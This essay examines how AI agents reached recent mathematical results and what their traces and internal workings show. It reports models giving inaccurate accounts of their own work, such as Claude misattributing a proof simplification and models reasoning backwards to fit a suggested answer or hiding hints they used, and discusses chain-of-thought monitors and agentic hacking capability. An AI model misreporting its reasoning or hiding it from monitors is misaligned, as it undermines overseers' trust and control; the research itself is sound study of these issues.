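An agent's trace is a record of its written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. An evaluator who can read the trace may be able to see whether the agent recognised why a formula suited a problem or tried formulas until one worked. Detailed accounts based on traces exist for two mathematical discoveries of 2026, and the mathematician who guided the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis wrote a letter about it. Some of the steps described in these documents narrowed the range of possible solutions, by ruling out a whole class of them or by describing the problem better, while others only tried one candidate at a time.

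### Thirty-one explorations of a graph problem

In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been stuck for several weeks on a problem for *The Art of Computer Programming*. The problem concerns m³ points labelled ijk, with each coordinate running from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows lead from each point to the points where i, j or k is one higher (m − 1 goes back to 0). The task is to find a general rule, for all m above 2, that divides the arrows into three closed tours, each visiting every point exactly once. Knuth had solved m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found separate solutions for every m from 4 to 16.

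In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) describes what happened when Stappers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the problem in Knuth's wording. Stappers told Claude to record the result of every experiment before starting the next, so the order of the work is known.

| Exploration | What Claude did | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restated the task as choosing a permutation at each point, then tested simple formulas | The restatement narrowed it; the formulas sampled it |
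| 2 | Tried brute force for m = 3, which was too slow | Sampled |
| 3–5 | Built one tour from a snaking pattern and studied the arrows left over | Narrowed, but led to a dead end |
| 15 | Sorted the points into layers by the remainder of i + j + k | Narrowed |
| 18 and 20 | Found single solutions by backtracking and simulated annealing | Sampled |
| Up to 25 | Ran simulated annealing on a larger scale | Sampled |
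| 27 | Rotated one tour to get the other two, which almost worked | Sampled |
| 29 | Proved that many variants of this idea were impossible | Narrowed |
| 30 | Noticed a pattern in a solution from exploration 20 | Narrowed |
| 31 | Turned the pattern into a rule and tested it for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 | Checked |

Simulated annealing makes random changes to a candidate solution and accepts changes that make it worse less often as the search continues. After exploration 25, Claude noted that this method could find solutions but not a general construction.

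In exploration 30, Claude noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. For m = 3 there are 27 points with six possible permutations at each, which makes 6^27, or about 10^21, combinations. If each of the three layers depends on one coordinate with three possible values, only nine choices of permutation remain, which makes 6^9, or about 10 million, combinations. The pattern therefore reduced the full search space by about 47 bits. Claude found it by studying a solution that annealing had produced ten explorations earlier, so this guidance came from the sampling.

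Knuth's later analysis suggests that a simpler search could also have worked. The case m = 3 has exactly 4,554 solutions. Treating all values strictly between 0 and m − 1 alike turns each solution into a candidate rule for larger odd m, and 760 of these rules are correct. Someone who had thought of extending solutions this way could have tried them at random and expected to find a correct rule after about six tries. But nobody knew this beforehand, and thinking of the right way to extend a solution would have taken most of the effort.

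Claude found its rule about an hour after the session began. Stappers tested the rule for every odd m up to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof. Stappers had to restart Claude after errors, which lost some earlier search results, and kept reminding it to document its progress. The restarts and reminders kept the work going but supplied no mathematics.

The same record also shows Claude failing on even values of m. It had found solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but saw no way to generalise them. When Stappers asked it to continue with even numbers, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. A slide summary of a later revision, *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth and Claude, 2026), reports that Stappers then suggested a standard constraint solver from Google. The solver found individual even solutions within seconds, but these did not lead to a rule either. Within days,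 Ho Boon Suan used one of OpenAI's programming models to find a rule for even m from 8 upwards. Claude therefore did not find the pattern despite having plenty of solved examples.

### Sixty sub-agents and the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Before anyone had a proof, mathematicians measured progress by the share of these zeros they could show were on the line. The record had stood at about 41.6% since 2020. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

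Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis itself. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, one instance of Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents, which ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. According to Anthropic, Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens, at least 15 times Rybin's estimate for the unit distance proof.

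Claude later wrote an account of the second session from its logs, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which sorts the launches by what they turned out to contribute:

| Contribution | Sub-agents launched |
|---|---|
| A core idea of the proof | 2 |
| Attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Material that helped the paper but was not part of the proof | 6 |
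| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Refereeing and checking | 13 |
| Writing the paper or searching the literature | 2 |

The launches were not independent, so this should not be read as a success rate of 2 in 60. One sub-agent tried to construct an object that would have settled the Riemann hypothesis. It failed because a quantity that needed to be positive was negative along a fifth to two fifths of the critical line at the heights it examined. The coordinator did nothing with this result for twelve hours, until Sumner asked for more ideas. It then proposed making use of the obstacle, since a limit on the number of "negative directions" in a certain mathematical form would also limit the number of zeros off the line.

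A sub-agent called E2 tried this plan but made no progress, because the number of negative directions was zero in every range it could compute. It counted the positive directions instead. If no zeros are repeated, each zero on the line contributes one positive direction. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair contributes one positive and one negative direction.

Suppose there are 100 zeros, with p pairs off the line and 100 − 2p zeros on it. Then there are at most (100 − 2p) + p = 100 − p positive directions. A calculation that uses only the primes shows that, high enough up the line, there are at least 75 positive directions. So p is at most 25, and at least 50 of the zeros are on the line.

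Sumner then told the coordinator to push the result to two thirds, a request it had predicted three minutes earlier. The coordinator briefed one sub-agent to choose better test functions, which raised the bound only to 50.66%. It briefed another to reduce how much each pair off the line weakened the argument. That sub-agent reached two thirds by finding a new matrix inequality, which was not the approach the coordinator had recommended. Combining the inequality with the better test functions gave the final 67.2%.

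The 30 unsuccessful attempts mostly sampled different branches of mathematics. The search narrowed when the coordinator saw a use for the obstacle, when E2 ruled out the original plan and reversed it, and when the later sub-agent found the inequality. If the attempts had been independent, one sub-agent could not have passed the obstacle to another. In its account, Claude traces no part of the proof to the 650 ideas from the first session. The coordinator read the 106 that had survived an initial review, judged that none was even a partial proof, and used them as a list of ideas not to repeat.

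Sumner's part was slightly larger than the announcement suggests. Three of the approaches began with mathematical ideas from Sumner, though none of the three led to the result. Sumner also set the two-thirds target and prompted the launch of E2 by asking for new directions. Sumner's messages affected what the agents worked on and how long they continued, but the methods in the proof came from Claude and the literature.

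Claude's recollection of who had done what also differed from the logs. An appendix on the discovery in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) credits a simplification of the proof to a fourth referee, D. According to the log-based account, referee A had proposed the simplification, B had independently noticed the gap it repaired, and D had made it rigorous. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, but it is a reason to check an agent's later account of its work against the logs, even when the agent has no obvious reason to mislead.

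### Thirty-seven silent minutes

The most detailed record is Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), an annotated transcript of E2's run of just over three and a half hours. It contains 54 messages and 53 tool calls. The export omits the model's private reasoning, so readers can see only how long E2's pauses lasted. However, E2 recorded much of its work in files, as its brief had instructed.

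| Time (UTC) | What E2 did |
|---|---|
| 21:29 | Received the plan to bound the number of negative directions |
| 22:18 | Wrote that this number was zero in every computable range |
| 22:31 | Wrote a test program that also calculated how many directions were provably positive |
| 23:33 | Finished a computation that found no negative directions |
| 23:48 | Wrote out the argument that half the zeros are on the line |
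| 00:33 | Wrote a full version for hostile referees |
| 00:48 | Listed ways it could be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new" |

The complete argument appeared at 23:48, after about 37 minutes with almost no output. The order of events is good evidence that E2 didn't try random formulas and explain the successful one afterwards. E2 rejected the original plan before running any computation, and set up half of the eventual argument 77 minutes before writing it out. It also predicted that about 75% of the directions would be provably positive, and later calculations from the primes gave between 75.7% and 76.6%.

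During the silent intervals, however, E2 may have searched through many alternatives before deciding to count positive directions, or it may have seen at once that it should. The origin of the coordinator's plan for E2 is also unclear. The coordinator had read several ideas from the first session that described the problem in terms of positive and negative directions, but according to Claude's account, the logs don't show whether these prompted the plan.

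### Who steered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean and that two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day. There was no conventional paper. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) puts the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages.

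The Lean code establishes that the theorem is true, but unlike a log, it contains only the deductions that survived, without the failed attempts or the order in which anyone thought of the steps. It may not even show the main idea. McBurnett writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that no human has read all of the code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

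The account of how the proof came about comes from Alpöge's letter, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at a point. Derivatives measure multiplicity for polynomials, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

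Alpöge wrote that he had been working on combining two ideas from a simpler "toy" setting, and that he guided the work to the corresponding situation in number theory. This led him and Claude to consider using chains of theta lifts to imitate multiplicity. A theta lift carries highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested that, for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have length √X. Alpöge presented this as one of tens of such contributions and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

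Alpöge narrowed the search a great deal by choosing the two ideas and the corresponding situation, probably before most of the computation. Claude's choice of √X as the length narrowed it further, but we can't tell how Claude arrived at it. There are only a few natural lengths, such as log X, √X and X, so Claude could have tested each one, or it could have worked out which one the argument required. Alpöge added "what else could it be?", which may mean that the choice was easy or only that it looks easy in hindsight. The passages Mowshowitz quotes don't describe the failed attempts, so we can't estimate how much sampling went on around these steps.

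The letter's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result on Stepanov determinants, and ends on 16 November, by which time Alpöge and Claude had proved a generalised version of the hypothesis. Some of the starting material may therefore have come from another company's model.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the proof required extensive guidance from Alpöge and that current AI could not have found it alone. The letter supports the first claim but can't establish the second, because it describes only what happened with guidance. Anthropic could test the second claim by giving the same version of Claude the problem many times without Alpöge's suggestions. The amount of computation would matter for this comparison, and Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month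 Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge did not disclose how much he had used.

### Turning traces into graphs

People know about these three cases because they succeeded. Ríos-García and colleagues instead ran agents on set tasks more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains, and studied the traces whether or not the agents found the answer. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure. In others, such as identifying ions in a solution or working out a molecule's structure (DENDRAL's old task), it had to form and test hypotheses.

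For a sample of the traces, a language model labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments to an answer. It then drew arrows between related steps, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. Every label and arrow had to come with a quotation from the trace. A program could then search the resulting graph for particular patterns.

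Suppose an agent guesses that a solution contains silver. It adds chloride, which should produce a white solid if the guess is right, but no solid forms. If the agent then drops the silver hypothesis, the graph links hypothesis, test, evidence and update in a loop. If it ignores the result and reports silver anyway, the evidence has no link to anything that follows.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
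|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents carried out scientific procedures without reasoning scientifically. The figures for ignored evidence and untested hypotheses support this conclusion better than the figures for revision do. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so interpreting the revision figures requires knowing how many traces contained evidence against the agent's current belief.

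Even ignored evidence is hard to interpret. Agents ignored evidence most often, at a rate of 82%, in domains where they mainly followed a procedure, yet the best agents did nearly perfectly on the guided versions of some of those tasks. Many routine tool results probably need no response. The 60% rate in domains that required hypotheses is more worrying, because the answer there was supposed to depend on the evidence.

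Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three models under test, produced the labels. In a check on 25 traces, it agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. This makes gross labelling errors unlikely, though 25 is a small sample. The labels are also based only on what an agent writes down, which may not reflect the reasoning behind its answer.

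### Starting an agent partway through

In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues collected successful and failed runs of each task. They replayed either the first one or two steps of a run, or all but the last one or two, and let a new agent continue from there. The replay included the tool calls, so the new agent's simulated laboratory was in the same state as in the earlier run at that point.

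On procedural tasks, giving agents just one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate. On tasks that required hypotheses, and in planning how to synthesise molecules, early steps didn't help, and agents improved only when given nearly the whole run. If the first steps are enough, the difficulty lay in getting started, but if an agent needs nearly the whole run, the difficulty was spread over the later steps or lay close to the end. Success after that much help is weak evidence of the agent's own ability, because the replayed steps may practically contain the answer.

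The study also estimated how much the scaffold matters. Its abstract attributes 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold. The main text instead attributes the 41.4% to reasoning ability, which Ríos-García and colleagues estimated for each model in each domain from its answers to separate diagnostic questions. Reasoning ability is only one way models differ, and the estimate depends on how well those questions measure it. The scaffold figure comes from two fairly similar designs, so it can't be applied to evolutionary search or to a coordinator with 60 sub-agents.

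The other two models were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, and all three are now well behind the leading ones. E2 dropped a plan when its own results went against it, which most of these agents failed to do. But Anthropic published E2's run because it led to a theorem, and one such run can't show how often newer models behave this way. To find out, someone would have to repeat the study with current models and include the failures.

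### Runs that nobody published

The log of a successful run, like an announcement, doesn't show how many other runs failed. Anthropic was unusually open in including the failed first session in its account, but readers still can't tell how many other problems its staff had given the model.

An account written after the fact leaves out more than a raw log does. OpenAI, for example, has published walkthroughs of how it arrived at some of its proofs, with headings for failed approaches. These can help a mathematician understand why an approach failed, but readers can't use them to count attempts, because someone chose which failures to describe.

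Even a complete log of every run would show only which choice the agent made at each decision, not how likely that choice was. A laboratory that has saved the agent's state could find out by adapting the replay experiment. It could return E2 to 23:33, just before E2 wrote out its argument, and let it continue a hundred times without access to the published result. If sixty of the runs switched to counting positive directions, the earlier work had made that step likely. If only one did, the original run was lucky, and the laboratory should expect to need many more attempts the next time.

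## Whether stated reasoning did the work

Continuing E2's run a hundred times from a saved point would show how likely its next step was, but not whether its written reasoning led to that step. A language model can reach an answer internally and then write an explanation that had no influence on that answer. Stated reasoning is faithful to the degree that it is the reasoning that produced the answer. Close reading can't establish faithfulness, even with labelled graphs like those of Ríos-García and colleagues, because an explanation added afterwards can look just like reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers therefore change the written reasoning, the prompt or the network itself, and see what happens to the answer.

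### Editing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four kinds of edit on the written reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters. One question described an invented country where 30% of people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of people own at least four. In another run, an inserted error changed the 24% to 20%. The model continued from there to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer had depended on the numbers in the text.

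| Edit | Possibility it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | The model had already settled on its answer | Large differences between tasks |
| Insert an error and let the model continue | The model ignores what it has written | Large differences between tasks |
| Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | Extra computing time helps, whatever the words | No gain in accuracy |
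| Reword the reasoning | The exact wording carries hidden information | Similar accuracy |

The written reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly with or without written reasoning, but writing out its reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%. It seems to have relied on the reasoning mainly where it needed to, except on a set of logic questions, where the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved the score.

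If editing a model's stated reasoning changes its answer, the answer almost certainly depended on that text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have corrected an inserted error or filled in deleted steps internally.

An evaluator could run the same test on the agent that designed pools for blood tests. Suppose that, in its trace, the agent compares infected samples with errors on a noisy line and then presents a design. The evaluator could delete the comparison, or add the false claim that two infected samples in one pool cancel out, and let the agent continue from there many times. If half the runs succeed with the original passage and one in a thousand without it, the agent's success depended on the passage. If the success rate stays the same, the agent may have remembered the design and added the comparison without using it. Neither result would show how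 the agent came to think of the comparison.

An evaluator who edits only the closing paragraphs of a trace could wrongly conclude that none of the trace affected the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the last steps of a chain often have little effect on the answer, or even a harmful one. On school mathematics problems, this began about 85% of the way through the chain.

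Even when the reasoning text influences the answer, the model's explanation may not mention it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The models gave the expected answer more than 99% of the time without the insertion, but mostly avoided that answer with it. They seldom gave the inserted thought as the reason, and did so even less often when it was extreme. Asking an agent how it made a discovery is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether its reasoning trace affected the result.

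### Planting a cue

Another design leaves the reasoning alone and adds a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the remark. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and found that cues swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic applied the method to models trained to reason at length. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

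Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only a finished write-up may miss most of them. The exact rates depend on how responses are classified, and three methods gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same 10,276 responses.

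An old paper that supplies the key idea for a discovery works much like a planted cue. If an evaluator initially thinks there is an even chance that an agent used such a paper, finding no mention of it in the trace lowers that chance only to 38% at Young's lowest rate of acknowledgement, but to 9% at the highest. These estimates hold only if rates from quiz questions also apply to research, which nobody has established. The rates could be too high for research, because a paper that leads to a discovery is a helpful hint, and Young cites a result in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

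Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), object that these tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Many influences shape a model's computation at once, and a short text has to leave some out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains that these tests labeled unfaithful were faithful by other measures. With larger reasoning budgets, models also mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The objection is fair for many purposes, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent used a particular paper, because an incomplete chain may leave that out.

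### Whether hard problems force reasoning into text

Written reasoning is likely to be more informative on research problems than on quizzes. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information forward through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). To build further on a result from a late layer, the model has to write something down and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. Rows of dots can't serve this purpose, because they add room for parallel work but carry no intermediate results.

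In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), the evaluation organisation METR tested the idea by giving models mathematics questions they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues needed decoding, such as a fake software record that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for decoding it.

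METR also had a second model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well on easy clues, which the solvers often didn't mention. A trace can therefore reveal how a model reached its answer even if the model doesn't report it. But METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may also have made the reasoning more open than usual.

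More recent models show the same pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families. When given simple hints toward a wrong answer, every model chose that answer without acknowledging the hint more often than it chose it with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for the most open models and 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, it was at most 5 points. Some models may have been unable or unwilling to decode the harder hints, so openness may not fully explain the low figure. METR avoided this problem by keeping only clues that its models could solve and usually used.

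How hard a task is depends on the model. Most of the models that Dhoot and Hao tested needed written steps to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models improve, they may therefore write out fewer of the steps in a discovery. Models usually wrote out the steps even when they could have decoded a hint silently, and concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task. Training could remove this habit.

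OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) includes tests closer to an evaluator's problem. Experts listed the few valid ways of solving a task, and a monitoring model tried to identify from the reasoning which steps the solver had taken. Across all the tests, which also covered cheating and bias, longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more compute. A laboratory that wants to understand a discovery afterwards could choose a smaller model with longer reasoning before the work begins.

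The argument from difficulty does not fully cover cross-domain reasoning, because it applies to long series of dependent steps, such as the calculations in a proof. Thinking of error-correcting codes while looking at blood samples may take only one step, and a model could complete that step before writing anything. The trace would then include all the work of adapting the code but not the reason the agent thought of codes.

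### Look-ahead and stored search in chess

Researchers have to examine the network itself to study steps that never appear in the text. Chess is a convenient place to start because people know what looking ahead involves. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network with the search switched off, so it picks a move in a single pass.

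In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should be using information about h4 when it chooses the knight move. The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then copied the internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original one. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example), the average drop in the odds of the correct first move was enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Among the squares not expected to matter, even the most sensitive one in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

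They also found a connection that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero, one number among about 1.5 million similar ones, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple program that read the network's internal values could name White's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when it read a network with random weights.

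This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only in difficult puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which is closer to what people mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it processes information up to seven moves ahead in some positions. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that this network can look ahead without acting on the result, because learned preferences can override its look-ahead.

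In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through later moves, to score about 15 billion moves from 10 million games. This would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, with no explicit search. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the network wasn't just remembering them.

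Training can therefore store much of the effect of a search in a network's weights. We can't tell from these results whether Ruoss and colleagues' network learned to judge positions well or to look ahead internally, as Leela does. In either case, it would play a strong move on the first attempt, with no trial and error in the log, because Stockfish had done the searching beforehand. A language model that proposes the right lemma at once may likewise be drawing on trial and error from its training.

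### Tracing steps in a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a partial copy of the model from units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they used the copy to map which features promoted which others. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated each map as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

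One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The map suggested that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Another prompt asked for a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before writing any of that line, the model had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers changed the features in these and other examples:

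| Change inside the model | Original output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| "California" in place of "Texas" | Austin | Sacramento |
| "Rabbit" suppressed before the second line | A line ending in "rabbit" | A line ending in "habit" |
| "Synonym" in place of "opposite", in a question about "small" | A word for "large" | A synonym of "small" |
| Adding 9 and 9 in place of adding 6 and 9, in a journal citation | 1995 | 1998 |

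The first two rows are evidence that the model infers an intermediate fact and plans a rhyme without writing either down. When the researchers injected a planned word into 25 other poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The Dallas map also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a remembered association and a two-step inference both contributed to the answer. When an evaluator asks which of the two produced a result, there may be no single answer.

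Lindsey and colleagues also found the model writing reasoning to fit a conclusion. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the result was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied that by 5, but the map showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for this division moved the model away from 0.8. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it gave the correct answer whatever the researchers suggested. An agent that found a design by trial could similarly work backwards from it to write a derivation, which might even be valid.

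### How networks represent analogies

The last two rows of the table are relevant to analogy because the model applies the same relation or method to different material. The features for "opposite" and "synonym" came from an English prompt, but swapping them also changed the answers to French and Chinese versions of the question. In the citation example, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal, which is 36 years after 1959. It used some of the same features as for the sum 36 + 59, even though nothing in the text mentioned addition.

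A relation can also correspond to a consistent difference between a network's internal representations, which are long lists of numbers. Earlier work found that the difference between the representations of "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests this with short sequences of digits. Taking the representation of 2 1 7, subtracting that of 3 1 0 and adding that of 3 5 0 should give something close to the representation of 2 5 7, since the only net change is from 1 to 5 in the middle. In networks trained on such sequences, the expected sequence was the closest match 99.2% of the time. This shows that the relation is available in the representations, but the experiment changed nothing inside a running network, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the relation.

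Neither result comes close to adapting coding theory to blood samples. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) notes that earlier studies of relations inside models mostly used simple tasks, such as antonyms, and focused on detecting a relation rather than on how the model uses it in more complex reasoning. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) is more theoretical and analyses a minimal transformer. It defines an analogy as inferring that two things that share some properties will share another. This definition leaves out the systems of relations that Gentner considered central, and a pool of blood and a noisy message share few properties.

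### From a single word to a discovery

Each of these network experiments concerns one chess move, one short answer or one line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues' maps each explain a single output token, and the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a discovery had five decisive steps, and the method had the same independent one-in-four chance of explaining each, it would explain all five in about one discovery in a thousand. Researchers would first have to find those steps in a trace that may run to millions of tokens.

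Editing the text works better at this length because it requires only a saved run and a way to continue it. Outsiders usually can't do this. For example, OpenAI released only a summary of the model's reasoning for the unit distance proof. OpenAI could delete the passage where the model first considers fields of growing degree and let the model continue from there. At Rybin's rough estimate of at most $100 for a full run, a hundred continuations with the passage and a hundred without it would cost no more than $20,000.

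## What the distinction changes in threat models

A threat model describes who could cause what harm, by what route and with what resources. One might describe a criminal group with a few thousand dollars and no specialist staff that uses an AI agent to break into company networks. If an agent does this in a test, developers and governments will want to know who could repeat it, what it would cost them, and what else the agent could do for them, all of which depend on how the agent succeeded.

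### What each explanation predicts

An agent that succeeds by search needs a cheap, reliable checker and enough money to run many trials. Without the checker, an actor using the agent may have thousands of candidates but can't tell which ones work. More money buys more candidates, so success should rise steadily with spending but stay rare where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

An agent that applies methods from one field to another has some reason to expect a method to work before trying it. It should therefore be able to complete some tasks that have no checker, and make fewer failed attempts. It would still need some testing, because analogies can mislead.

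An agent that relies on recall should succeed quickly with published methods but achieve little beyond them. It can still be dangerous, because it gives more people access to methods that only specialists knew how to find.

### How success grows with spending

The best evidence on spending comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI and the security company Irregular let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

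Success grows smoothly with the token budget across a collection of tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so each larger budget brings more of the harder tasks within reach. Raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. Success on any one task can arrive more suddenly. For example, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Anyone modeling the threat of one particular harm therefore can't count on a gradual warning.

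McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a checker helps by letting six models submit answers repeatedly. In one condition, the models learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other, only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback mattered less on three sets of programming and mathematics tasks, perhaps because the agents could run code to check their own work.

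On HealthBench, where models answer medical questions and a grader scores them against doctors' criteria, increasing the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget among ten attempts, the chance that at least one answer reached a fairly good score rose from 50% to 78%. The models could produce better answers but often replaced them with worse ones. A user without the grader would not know which answer to keep.

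### Software security and biology

In software security, trials are cheap and a program can often check whether one succeeded. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for unknown flaws in an operating system. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and found one especially serious flaw, along with several dozen other findings. An automatic tool could reliably confirm the kind of error the researchers were looking for. They chose unknown flaws partly because the model could not have remembered them from its training data.

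More spending doesn't help with every security task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents' success rose with spending on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at a lower cost than some other models, and more expensive runs didn't necessarily do better.

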